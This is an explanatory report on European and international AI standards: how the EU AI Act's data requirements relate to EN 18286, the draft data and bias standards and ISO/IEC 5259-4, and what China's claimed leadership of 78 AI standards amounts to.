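Under Article 43, AI in products goes through the assessment required by the product's own law. The X-ray company's fracture software is a medical device, and diagnostic software normally belongs to a risk class that requires a notified body, so the company would need an outside assessment whatever standard it applied. Some other product laws, such as the one for toys, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI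 keeps this option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover *all* the AI Act's requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity.

The toy maker can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. If the Commission cited standards for everything except data, it would still need a notified body. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 could not fill the gap, because it is not a harmonised standard in the legal sense.

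| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Do harmonised standards change this? | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other Annex III uses | The provider | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices such as fracture software | A notified body | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Products whose own law offers self-assessment to users of harmonised standards | A notified body, or the manufacturer | Yes | 2 August 2028 |

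Europe may also be short of assessors. The July 2026 law cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as one reason for its changes. As a stopgap, it lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices or other products assess the AI in them too, provided the authorities have checked their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. JTC 21 is also writing a conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285, which Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed as in development in July.

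### What an assessor sees of the data

Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also describe its validation and testing data and include dated and signed test reports. A smaller company may give this information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

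The same annex requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has applied. A provider that has applied none must describe its own solutions in detail and list any other relevant standards it used. EN ISO/IEC 5259-4 belongs in that second list, and this is the firmest basis for Fan's phrase "technical reference". An assessor will see the standard listed there but doesn't have to draw any conclusion from it.

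A notified body can check more than the documents. Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and test data where the assessment requires it, remotely if necessary. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and as a last resort it can examine the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the notified body has to explain why, and the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The amended Article 43 extends these powers to AI in products. If a notified body decided that 12% was too small a share of scans from people over 65, the X-ray company would have to find more scans, retrain the model and repeat its tests, which would cost far more than correcting a document.

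### EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act

A quality management system is the set of procedures an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of high-risk AI to have one, and it must include procedures for collecting, labelling, storing and filtering data. EN 18286 describes how to set up such a system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, especially Article 17.

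*Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole Act. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore has to start from the law, while one that follows ISO/IEC 5259-4 can start from its own requirements.

The layout of EN 18286 also reflects its legal purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry version, cites a Commission request in its foreword and relates the standard to the Act's requirements in Annex ZA. Two more annexes compare the text with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The European drafters thus wrote their own requirements but showed users of the international standards how the texts correspond.

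The members struggled to agree on the draft. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to January 2026, and ETUC reported that the draft failed on both the number of members in favour and their share of the population. Members and other participants sent 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March to discuss the disputed ones. CEN-CENELEC dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July, which may be the date of publication. It also records that the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites the standard, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October.

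| | EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | International text, taken over unchanged | Written in Europe in answer to a Commission request |
| Meaning of "quality" | Data meet the organisation's requirements | The provider complies with the Act |
| Link to the Act | None | An annex relates the standard to the Act |
| Public enquiry | Passed | Failed, then revised and approved |
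| Official Journal | No sign of a citation | Cited in October 2026 |

The Lithuanian Standards Board received no comments on ISO/IEC 5259-4. That figure covers one small country, while the total for EN 18286 covers everyone who took part, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast makes sense, because national bodies have far more reason to argue over a text that inspectors will use than one that companies can ignore.

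A standard that begins as an international project can still have legal effect in Europe. Europe joined the work on ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the automatic recording of events in AI systems, while the text was still in development. ETUC expected the resulting standard to support at least part of Article 12, on record-keeping, if the Commission approves it. ISO/IEC 5259-4 was probably too far along for Europe to join in the same way when the Commission issued its first request in May 2023, 14 months before ISO and IEC published the standard.

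The legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. In its request for standards, the European Commission summarises Article 40 as creating a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. The July 2026 law, however, refers to a presumption that also covers the part of the Act containing Article 17, so the legislators evidently saw no obstacle to including it. Either way, EN 18286 can help a provider show that it has procedures for managing data, but not that a particular dataset is representative or sufficiently free of errors.

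### prEN 18284, the draft for Article 10

The draft European standard for data in high-risk AI systems is prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. DIN lists the project's start date as 5 September 2024, less than two months after ISO/IEC 5259-4 came out. The draft contains requirements and guidance on creating and managing datasets. Unlike ISO/IEC 5259-4, it also defines measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, the four properties that Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires in slightly different words.

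Davenport, whose group is responsible for the draft, showed its structure in June 2025. The table uses the headings of both documents to compare that structure with the nearest parts of ISO/IEC 5259-4.

| Clause of prEN 18284 (June 2025) | Subject | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 5259-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Governance of datasets, including planning | Principles, general framework and planning stages |
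| 7 | Raw data | Acquisition and preparation |
| 8 | Annotations | Labelling |
| 9 | Release of a dataset | Provisioning |
| 10 | Maintenance and retirement | Decommissioning |
| 11 | Use of datasets in AI, especially for testing | Provisioning, in part |

Both documents cover much the same stages of the data life cycle. The main difference is that prEN 18284 ties the work on data to the Act and to other European standards. Its Clause 6 covers Article 10(2) and links this work to the provider's quality management system. Its clauses on raw data and annotations both cover data poisoning, which means tampering with data to make a model misbehave, and refer to the planned cybersecurity standard on that subject. Both clauses also refer to the planned bias standard for removing bias.

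Clause 11 stresses the "semantic independence" of test data. Davenport's slides do not define the term, but it presumably means that test examples should differ from training examples in substance, not just be separate files. For example, a model trained on one scan of a broken wrist has an unfair advantage when tested on another scan of the same wrist.

#### The bias standard

The companion draft, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from a model's design. In June 2025 it had separate clauses on assessing bias, reducing it, and limiting the harm from bias that remains. A hiring company might assess bias by comparing how often its software recommends men and women, reduce it by correcting unfair labels in old application records, and limit the remaining harm by having a person review certain rejections. Davenport asked for help with the measures of bias, which suggests the group found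 them difficult.

The scope of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes bias that the provider and deployer (the organisation using the system) do not want "according to their specification". This wording is uncomfortably close to the fairness principle of ISO/IEC 5259-4. But the European scope adds "in the context of the AI Act", so a provider should not be able to avoid addressing discrimination by leaving it out of the specification. How well the standard prevents this depends on its detailed requirements.

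#### Does it cite ISO/IEC 5259?

There is no public evidence that prEN 18284 cites any part of the 5259 series. JTC 21 keeps its unfinished projects confidential, and Davenport's outline of the draft mentions only one international standard, ISO 12792 on transparency, which supplies the terms for the clause on releasing datasets. Davenport also asked for more input on the governance and life cycle of datasets, a month after CEN had approved ISO/IEC 5259-4, which covers that subject. The group evidently did not think that standard had settled the matter.

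The final text may still include a reference. Part 2 is the most likely candidate, because JTC 21's 2024 technical report on data governance already adapted quality characteristics and measures from it. The effect would depend on the kind of reference. If prEN 18284 required companies to apply certain clauses of Part 4, for example on labelling, assessors would check compliance with those clauses, and companies would have to buy and use the text. A bibliography entry would only recommend Part 4 as reading. A comparison like those in EN 18286 would show companies already using Part 4 how much of their work they could keep.

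#### How far the drafts have got

The working group spent three days on both drafts in Delft in January 2026 and planned to submit them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. The bias draft has since moved ahead, and DIN lists a published German edition dated November 2026. DIN's project page for prEN 18284 still showed no published draft in August. Even if its enquiry had opened on 1 September, the usual 12 weeks would have ended on 24 November, the day of SAMR's press conference, so CEN and CENELEC cannot have approved the standard by then.

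### The attempt to speed up the drafting

The standards missed the August 2025 deadline in the Commission's second request. In October 2025, with most of them still far from ready, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. If the national members approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the second vote and address the comments in the next version.

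The faster drafts covered datasets and bias, among other subjects. Several committee members objected, warning that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The critics have a point about the working groups, which would receive the drafts only "for information and final comments". Postponing comments is also awkward for companies, because a provider might build its procedures around a first edition whose known faults the committee was already correcting. CEN also skips the second vote when it adopts an unmodified ISO text, but the national members of ISO and IEC have already voted on that text, whereas the European drafts would have had only one vote in all. Still, a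 draft can fail that vote, as EN 18286 did in January 2026.

The new procedure did not produce the drafts fast enough. All the standards were supposed to be available in the fourth quarter of 2026, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the end of the German consultation on the risk management standard. The data standard was further behind.

Legislators moved the legal deadlines instead. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*. In its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ETUC had expected the proposal to have little effect on JTC 21's work. The fixed dates help companies plan,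 but they also mean that Article 10 will apply even if prEN 18284 is not ready.

EN 18286 was approved about five months after it failed its enquiry, and the Commission cited it about four months later. If prEN 18284 failed an enquiry ending in February 2027 and then took equally long, the Commission would cite it in November 2027, a few weeks before the requirements apply to hiring software. Makers of medical devices would have eight more months. Under the new law, the Commission is expected to have standards, common specifications or guidance in place in time, but the requirements are not postponed again if it fails to do so.

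### What a provider can use in the meantime

No standard currently gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 10. EN 18286 is the obvious basis for the procedures around the data, such as deciding who approves a dataset and which records to keep. The provider has to take its targets for the data themselves from Article 10, and can use ISO/IEC 5259-4 to organise the work and ISO/IEC 5259-2 to choose measures.

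Two European documents can help with the parts that ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers poorly. JTC 21's technical report on data governance relates the AI Act and the GDPR to the need for standards and includes case studies, some from healthcare. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted an international specification on treating unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers. It would suit both the fracture software and the hiring software. Davis and Schmidt point out that neither document is a full standard. The published draft of prEN 18283 is a better guide to what the European bias standard will require, although it may change. A company can comment on such drafts through its national standards body while the enquiry is open.

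CMS advises companies to focus on measures that will last whatever the final standards contain, including data governance, documentation and bias testing. This is sensible because the expensive parts of the work take longest. The X-ray company can rewrite a procedure in a week when prEN 18284 appears, but it might need a year to collect 2,570 scans of older patients. It should also record each patient's age and hospital from the start, because it may not be able to recover them later.

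The company's obligations could still change. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where existing product laws, including the one on medical devices, already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It may limit the Act's requirements there, including those in Article 10. The Commission must also request standards that help manufacturers comply with the Act and their product law together. These standards are supposed to build on AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, so their data provisions will have to wait for prEN 18284.

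Products already on the market have more time. If the X-ray company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The law does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. A company that wanted to avoid the requirements would therefore have a reason not to improve its training data, even though Article 10 is meant to improve it.

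## What does "China-led" mean, and what do the 78 standards count?

A standard is China-led if Chinese experts proposed the project or edited the text. These experts write the first draft and do much of the work, but other countries vote on whether the text becomes a standard. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is almost certainly China-led. The 78 figure is harder to check, because it includes projects still in development and reports of the press conference name only a few of the 78.

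### From proposal to publication

A project begins with a form, a draft outline and someone willing to edit the text. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records an example from the committee's October 2024 meeting in Versailles. The committee's working group on data, WG 2, recommended a standard framework for describing machine-learning models. SC 42 asked its manager to hold a twelve-week ballot and supported the nomination of Wanzhong Ma, from China, as project editor. Britain and the United States objected, and seven other countries abstained. The project went ahead, and in December 2025 SESEC listed it among the standards that Chinese experts were developing.

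Such objections were common and were not limited to proposals with Chinese editors. Five of the six proposals that the meeting sent to a ballot drew at least one objection. Three of those five had an Indian editor, one had a Korean editor and one had a Chinese editor.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook the two organisations share, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the participating members who vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five members must also promise to work on the project, so no country can start one alone.

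A working group then drafts the text. Its members attend as individual experts, although national standards bodies nominate them. The committee sends drafts to those national bodies, which reply with comments, and the working group decides how to deal with each comment. Two formal votes usually follow. Countries can still ask for technical changes in the first, called the enquiry, but can only accept or reject the final draft in the second.

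The table shows these stages for ISO/IEC 5259-4. The first two dates come from a history of the committee by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), and the enquiry draft's date comes from GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC DIS 5259-4* (2023).

| Stage | What happens | ISO/IEC 5259-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | SC 42 agrees to hold the ballot in April 2020 |
| Project plan | The committee assigns the work to a group | October 2020, to WG 2 |
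| Enquiry | Countries vote and comment on a full draft | Draft dated 21 June 2023 |
| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no | Draft dated 15 March 2024 |
| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | July 2024 |

A text passes either formal vote if at least two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count. China has one vote, the same as Luxembourg. If 40 participating members voted yes or no, and nobody else voted, eleven negative votes would stop the text.

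The process took four years and three months. China's national data committee, which one of the Chinese announcements credited, cannot have led the drafting, because the experts had a complete text by June 2023, more than a year before the committee existed. That text's scope already began with nearly the same words as the published version's.

### What an editor and a convenor can decide

The editor turns the group's discussions into text and usually suggests how to answer comments. This gives the editor some power, especially early in drafting. For example, an editor who thinks labelling is important can give it its own clause in the first outline. Anyone who disagrees then has to persuade the group to remove the clause, which is harder than keeping it out in the first place.

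But the editor can't keep a sentence that the group has agreed to delete, or declare the text finished. The committee appoints editors and can replace them. The Directives require project leaders to set aside their national position, though they still know what their employers want.

A convenor calls a working group's meetings, sets its agenda and judges when its experts have reached consensus. A good convenor can keep a project moving, but the role also allows a biased one to give some topics more time than others. Convenors serve for up to three years at a time. They cannot approve a standard, and if they misjudge the consensus, national members can still object in their comments and votes.

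Even a committee's chair can face questions about its work. SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2025) describes a case from a November 2025 meeting of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. Yu Yuntao, the Chinese chair of the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, had to answer questions from Japan, the United States and Britain about what the subcommittee was entitled to work on. A special group of experts from various countries will clarify its scope.

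### Who wrote ISO/IEC 5259-4?

SC 42's history does not list the country that proposed Part 4 or the part's editor. The main evidence for Chinese leadership is a December 2025 report in which SESEC attributes the standard to experts from China's national AI committee. SESEC was reporting on a meeting where Fan Kefeng and a colleague presented the committee's work, so the attribution probably came from the same institute that made the 2026 announcement, which weakens it as confirmation.

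SC 42's own records support other parts of that list. They name Chinese editors for three of the list's six published documents: Wanzhong Ma for an overview of computational approaches, Xiaoqi Cao for a text on controlling automated systems, and Ruiqi Li for one on knowledge engineering. They also confirm Ma's nomination for the framework on describing models, which was still in development. None of the records contradicts the list on authorship, so SESEC's entry for ISO/IEC 5259-4 is probably right too.

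Experts from other countries led most of the rest of the series. In an October 2024 resolution, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 re-appointed Kyoung-Sook Kim, from Japan, as editor of Part 2, on data quality measures. Gyeung-Min Kim, from Korea, edited Part 5, on governance, and Stephen Kwan, from the United States, edited Part 6, on visualisation. The resolution does not cover Parts 1, 3 and 4, which came out in July 2024. Of these, SESEC's list of Chinese-led work includes only Part 4, so Chinese experts probably did not lead Parts 1 and 3.

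Many people besides these editors worked on the texts. The German working group on data, which DIN's *ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) lists alongside WG 2, could comment on the drafts, as could experts from every other participating country. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another. ISO normally sends ballot results only to its members, so outsiders cannot easily learn who voted for Part 4 or whose comments changed it.

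The convenors of WG 2, which developed ISO/IEC 5259-4, came mainly from the United States. The committee's history up to November 2024 lists Wo Chang and David Boyd, both from the American national body, and an unnamed interim convenor. "China-led" is a fair short description of the standard because the text had Chinese leadership, but "Chinese standard" would be wrong because WG 2 had mostly American leadership.

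### China's posts in SC 42

According to ISO, the secretariat of SC 42 is ANSI, the American standards body, and its chair until the end of 2027 is Wael Diab, also from the United States. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 19 posts in all. The table shows the number of posts by national body, including the co-convenors who represent partner committees in joint working groups.

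| National body | Posts | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, committee manager, data (WG 2), finance |
| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness (two posts), finance |
| Japan | 3 | Use cases and applications (two posts), health |
| United Kingdom | 2 | Testing (two posts) |
| China | 1 | Computational approaches (WG 5) |
| Australia, France, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | Various joint groups |

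China has convened WG 5 since the group began. The group's subjects include how to measure a model's performance and how to train models efficiently. Most of the Chinese-led documents on SESEC's list fall within WG 5's field, but ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not.

In its December report, SESEC also lists China as convenor of WG 2 and secretary of WG 5. The committee's plan, circulated three months earlier, names Boyd as convenor of WG 2 and lists no secretary for WG 5. Boyd may have handed over during the autumn. SC 42 appointed several convenors in October 2024 for 2025 to 2027, but none for WG 2, so its convenor's term may have ended before theirs. Alternatively, SESEC may have repeated a mistake. A change in late 2025 would have come too late to affect ISO/IEC 5259-4.

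Editorships are a better measure of who drafts the standards. The October 2024 resolution re-appointed editors to 27 positions. Germany, Britain and Japan had four each, Korea had three, and China, the United States, Canada and India had two each. The list leaves out some projects, including at least one under Chinese leadership, so China's share may have been higher. Chinese experts are also more numerous than these posts suggest. SESEC counts over 100 in SC 42, which has more than 800 experts altogether.

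China holds more senior posts elsewhere. Chinese experts chair the subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces and convene JTC 1's working group on smart cities. SESEC's newsletter reports that, across all fields, China took on 26 new committee secretariats in its latest five-year plan period, and that its experts chair 30 more technical committees and convene 486 more working groups than before. These figures come from Chinese officials and show growth, not China's share of the total.

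### What the 78 standards are

Sun Wei, the official from China's market regulator who gave the figure, divided the 78 into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular industries. A foundational standard applies to AI in any field, as ISO/IEC 5259-4 does. The industry standards cover uses such as smart cities and manufacturing.

The headline of the Chinese Xinhua story by Wang (王) uses the verb 制定, "formulate" or "set", which could suggest that the standards are finished. Sun's own statement uses 研制, "develop", for both groups. A country can lead the development of a standard that does not exist yet and that other members may still reject.

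It is also less clear that China leads all 49 industry standards. In Wang's version, 15 technical bodies "take the lead in promoting" their development. Fu's (付) report in *Science and Technology Daily* leaves out "take the lead", and its headline claims Chinese leadership only for the 29. Xinhua's English story opens by saying that China has spearheaded all 78, but then says the regulator coordinated the 15 bodies' work on the 49.

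Fu's examples are at very different stages:

- For smart cities, a standard on using AI in a city's operating model has become an official project, with experts from 16 countries. Nobody can apply it yet.
- For manufacturing, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance is out. Fu describes it as the first international standard on using AI to maintain industrial equipment.
- For water supply, two standards have appeared, one with general guidelines on management and one on managing data.
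- For logistics, Fu mentions no standard at all, only that China initiated an ISO committee on innovative logistics and runs its secretariat.

It is also unclear whether the water standards should count as AI standards, because a standard on managing a water company's data may be useful for AI without being mainly about AI. The total depends on how closely a standard must concern AI to be counted, and Sun gave no rule for this.

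The other 78 standards announced on the same day are a separate set of Chinese national standards, due for translation into 12 languages. China wrote them for its own use, and no other country had to vote for them. Their subjects include AI agents and machine vision, according to the *Beijing News*. Translating a Chinese standard into Lao makes it easier to use in Laos but does not make it an international standard. The two totals appear to match by coincidence.

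### Why SESEC counted 11 and Sun counted 29

In December 2025, SESEC counted eleven documents under Chinese leadership in SC 42, six published and five in development. Eleven months later, Sun put the number of foundational standards alone at 29. The table lists SESEC's eleven documents.

| Document | Subject | Type | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Data quality process | Standard | Published |
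| ISO/IEC 5392 | Knowledge engineering | Standard | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Control of automated AI systems | Technical specification | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance in classification | Technical specification | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Technical report | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Computational approaches | Technical report | Published |
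| ISO/IEC 25623 | Description of models | Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance in several kinds of task | Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | Standard | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42112 | Efficient training | Technical specification | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | In development |

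Only two of the six published documents are full international standards. A technical specification is a step below a standard, and is used when the technology is still changing or the members are not ready to agree on a standard. A technical report only provides information, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. SESEC calls all six "standards" in its heading, as people in the field often do. It also counts the 2022 specification on classification and its broader replacement separately.

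The figures probably differ because Sun was counting work in more committees. SESEC's figure covers only SC 42, while Sun spoke of ISO and IEC as a whole, and many of their other committees deal with technology that uses AI. Sun also named human–computer interaction as one of the main areas of the foundational work, but none of SESEC's eleven titles concerns it. ISO and IEC have a separate subcommittee for user interfaces, where such a project would naturally belong. Without a list, nobody can tell how many of the 29 belong to other committees.

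New projects probably explain part of the difference too, but hardly all of it. China would have needed 18 more projects within SC 42 in eleven months. The whole committee added 17 in the year to September 2025 and 23 in the year before, and their editors came from many countries.

Officials may also have used broader criteria than SESEC did. They could have included preliminary projects, which a committee registers before deciding whether to write a standard, or texts that Chinese experts edited jointly with others. They could also have counted each part of a series or each revision separately. These explanations are plausible, but Sun did not confirm any of them in published remarks.

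Chinese totals have been hard to reconcile before. According to SESEC's newsletter, officials reported that China had led the development of 1,079 international standards in all fields during the five-year plan period, but the same article gives 532 as the number whose formulation China led. The smaller figure may cover only finished standards, but the article does not explain the difference.

According to SESEC, 2024 guidelines from China's industry ministry also set a target for the country to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. Taking part in a standard is easier than leading one, so China could have met the target even on a narrow count. Still, a numerical target gives those reporting progress a reason to include borderline cases.

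In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Against those totals, SESEC's figures from three months later would give China about 15% of the published documents and 8% of the active projects. These shares are substantial for one of 49 participating members but fall far short of control of the committee. If all 29 of Sun's foundational standards belonged to SC 42, China would lead more than a quarter of the committee's documents and projects. That would be hard to reconcile with China having two of the 27 re-appointed editors.

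Calculating a similar share for the 78 standards is impossible because the denominator would have to include every AI-related project in ISO and IEC, from logistics to water, chosen by the rule Sun used.

### The proposal on generative AI risks

The last document on SESEC's list, ISO/IEC TS 25568, will give guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems. Xinhua mentions two such risks, deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) and the "poisoning" of models. At the press conference, the market regulator said that China developed the guideline jointly with several countries and that it was the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

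Every approved proposal in SC 42 involves several countries, because at least five members must commit to a project before it can start. The Chinese contributors include experts from Alibaba Cloud, who were also drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject.

Whether the proposal was the first depends on what counts as governance. By September 2024, SC 42 had already begun to amend two of its basic standards to cover generative AI. One, on AI concepts and terminology, had a German editor, and the other, on machine-learning systems, had a British editor. Most people would not call a list of definitions governance, though regulators and companies need agreed terms before they can write rules.

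A closer rival came from India. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on guidance for the quality of data that generative AI produces, with Shrikant Bhat, from India, as the proposed editor. Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States objected, but the committee's 2025 plan lists the subject among its new areas of work, next to the risks of generative AI. Checking the quality of a system's output is arguably part of governing it, and the Indian proposal may have come first, since the Versailles resolutions do not mention the Chinese one.

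General standards also cover generative AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing the risks of AI and is not restricted to older kinds. The Chinese-led project may well be the first in SC 42 devoted to the risks of generative AI. To support the much broader claim of "the world's first", the regulator would also have to rule out earlier proposals in other organisations, such as the International Telecommunication Union, and Xinhua's report does not mention any such comparison.

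The word "proposal" is slightly out of date as well. In December 2025, SESEC described the text as an approved work item, meaning it had passed the first vote and experts could start drafting. Xinhua's report gives no publication date. Once the members approve the text, ISO and IEC will publish it as a technical specification and review it within three years, when they can keep, revise or withdraw it, or turn it into a full standard.

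## Does Chinese leadership of AI standards matter to Europe and to AI companies?

Leading the development of a standard can bring advantages if the text requires a patented technology or prescribes a test that suits one company's products. The freely available pages of ISO/IEC 5259-4 do neither. Its adoption in Europe gives Chinese exporters and European developers about the same small benefit.

### The case for shared standards

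Chinese officials argue that common standards make trade cheaper. The CCTV report that TMTPost carried in November 2026 describes China's work with foreign AI committees as building a system of mutually recognised standards. Under such a system, a company could test a product once and use the results in both markets.

In its resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, the European Parliament warns that diverging rules on AI can fragment markets and raise trade costs. It asks the Commission to use international standards to stop these differences from becoming unjustified trade barriers.

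A shared text does not guarantee these savings. China's national standard for calculating a product's carbon footprint is a modified version of ISO 14067. SESEC compared the EU and Chinese methods for electric car batteries and found that they share the same core logic but differ in how they treat green electricity, battery lifetime and recycling. So a manufacturer would probably have to calculate the footprint twice, even though the rules have a common origin.

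Mutual recognition also takes time. In June 2026, European and Chinese experts met at ETSI to discuss the energy efficiency of digital technology. According to SESEC, they agreed that aligning their measurements was the most urgent task, and they preferred to run pilot projects before attempting mutual recognition. Mutual recognition is unlikely to come faster for the fairness of hiring software, which is harder to measure than the power consumption of data centres.

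### The case for caution

Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, expressed the European worry in general terms in October 2026: "Europe must continue to set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere" (quoted in EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). In its resolution, the Parliament says standards are increasingly used as tools of strategic influence, and asks the Commission to cooperate on AI standards with trusted partners, preferably democracies. It criticises China by name for its export restrictions on rare earths, but not for its work on standards.

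The United States has been more direct. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, complains that Chinese companies have influenced international work on AI governance by trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Some people who work closely with China also see a political purpose. SESEC's director, Betty Xu, told a webinar in April 2026 that standards had become tools of political and economic leverage for China. Chinese officials are open about wanting influence. That month, Yang Xudong, who heads the electronics department of China's industry ministry, urged a national committee on computer chips to help turn Chinese technical solutions into global standards. Fu (付) says China's work on international AI standards is moving from "active participation" to leadership.

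The EU also wants to lead on AI standards. The resolution that warns about strategic influence also asks the Commission to promote the EU's own model of AI as an international standard. Wanting to lead is therefore weak evidence of intent to harm anyone. Whether leaders can write terms that favour themselves matters more.

### What the leader of a standard can gain

International standards sometimes draw on national ones. In June 2026, China announced that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had approved a Chinese proposal for a standard on the security of platforms that coordinate vehicles and roads. According to SESEC, the proposal draws on a standard from the China Society of Automotive Engineers. If the ITU's final text stays close to that standard, companies that already follow it will have less to change than their competitors.

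Europe has long benefited from the same mechanism. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies to study who influences international standards. They argued that European companies had an advantage over American ones because Europe's national standards bodies fitted the structure of ISO and IEC better. These bodies gave companies early information and represented them effectively, while competing American organisations did not. The research predates most of China's rise in this field and does not measure profits, but it suggests that China's centralised system could be effective for similar reasons.

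The size of the advantage depends on what the standard contains. In mobile telephony, companies own patents on methods that the standards require, and collect royalties from phone makers. A test method can also favor one company even when no patent is involved. For example, a standard that measured speech recognition only on quiet recordings would give high scores to software that fails in noisy rooms. A standard that only describes management steps gives companies fewer ways to gain an advantage, because companies with different products can all follow it.

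Defenders usually reply to critics that many countries vote on a standard, and that a text fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. The vote is good protection against terms that many governments openly dislike, but it is less useful against a technical detail that only a few delegates understand, especially if the editor put it in the first draft.

National votes also do little to counter interests that companies in several countries share. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that industry is the largest group taking part in ISO, and that companies can steer its choices in their favour. Large Chinese and American developers might both prefer a standard that lets them set their own targets. In that case, a vote by country would not reveal the conflict between the developers and the people their systems affect.

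A direct way to test for Chinese influence on ISO/IEC 5259-4 would be to compare successive drafts and trace each change to the expert who requested it. Outsiders can do little of this without the members' comments. The June 2023 draft has a similar scope, which suggests that at least the basic framing survived the two votes. But the working group had already discussed the text for almost three years by then, and any member may have proposed the wording.

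### Does ISO/IEC 5259-4 favour China?

There is little evidence that leading the standard gives Chinese companies a commercial advantage. The pages that are free to read contain no patented method, compulsory tool or numerical limit that would favour a Chinese product. Chinese experts knew the text before most other people did, but that head start has little value by now because the standard has been on sale to anyone since July 2024, more than three years before Article 10 of the AI Act starts to apply.

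Companies that sell labelling services may gain more than others, because the standard gives their customers a recognised way to order and check the work. Some of these companies are Chinese, but the standard also helps their competitors in India, Kenya and Europe.

The standard fits Chinese policy better than it fits the interests of any particular Chinese company. At a meeting that SESEC attended in December 2025, Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) said that general-purpose Chinese models relied largely on foreign datasets and that good Chinese data were scarce. China was therefore building high-quality datasets faster as part of a national AI strategy. An accepted process for managing data quality supports that effort. But the standard does not oblige anyone else to use the resulting datasets, and European developers also need good data.

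The labelling clause of ISO/IEC 5259-4 also largely overlaps with China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services, which require companies to write clear labelling instructions, train labellers and check samples of their work. The rules were not the original reason for the standard, because SC 42 agreed to put the project to a vote in 2020. Article 10 of the AI Act also names labelling, so the subject is not specific to China.

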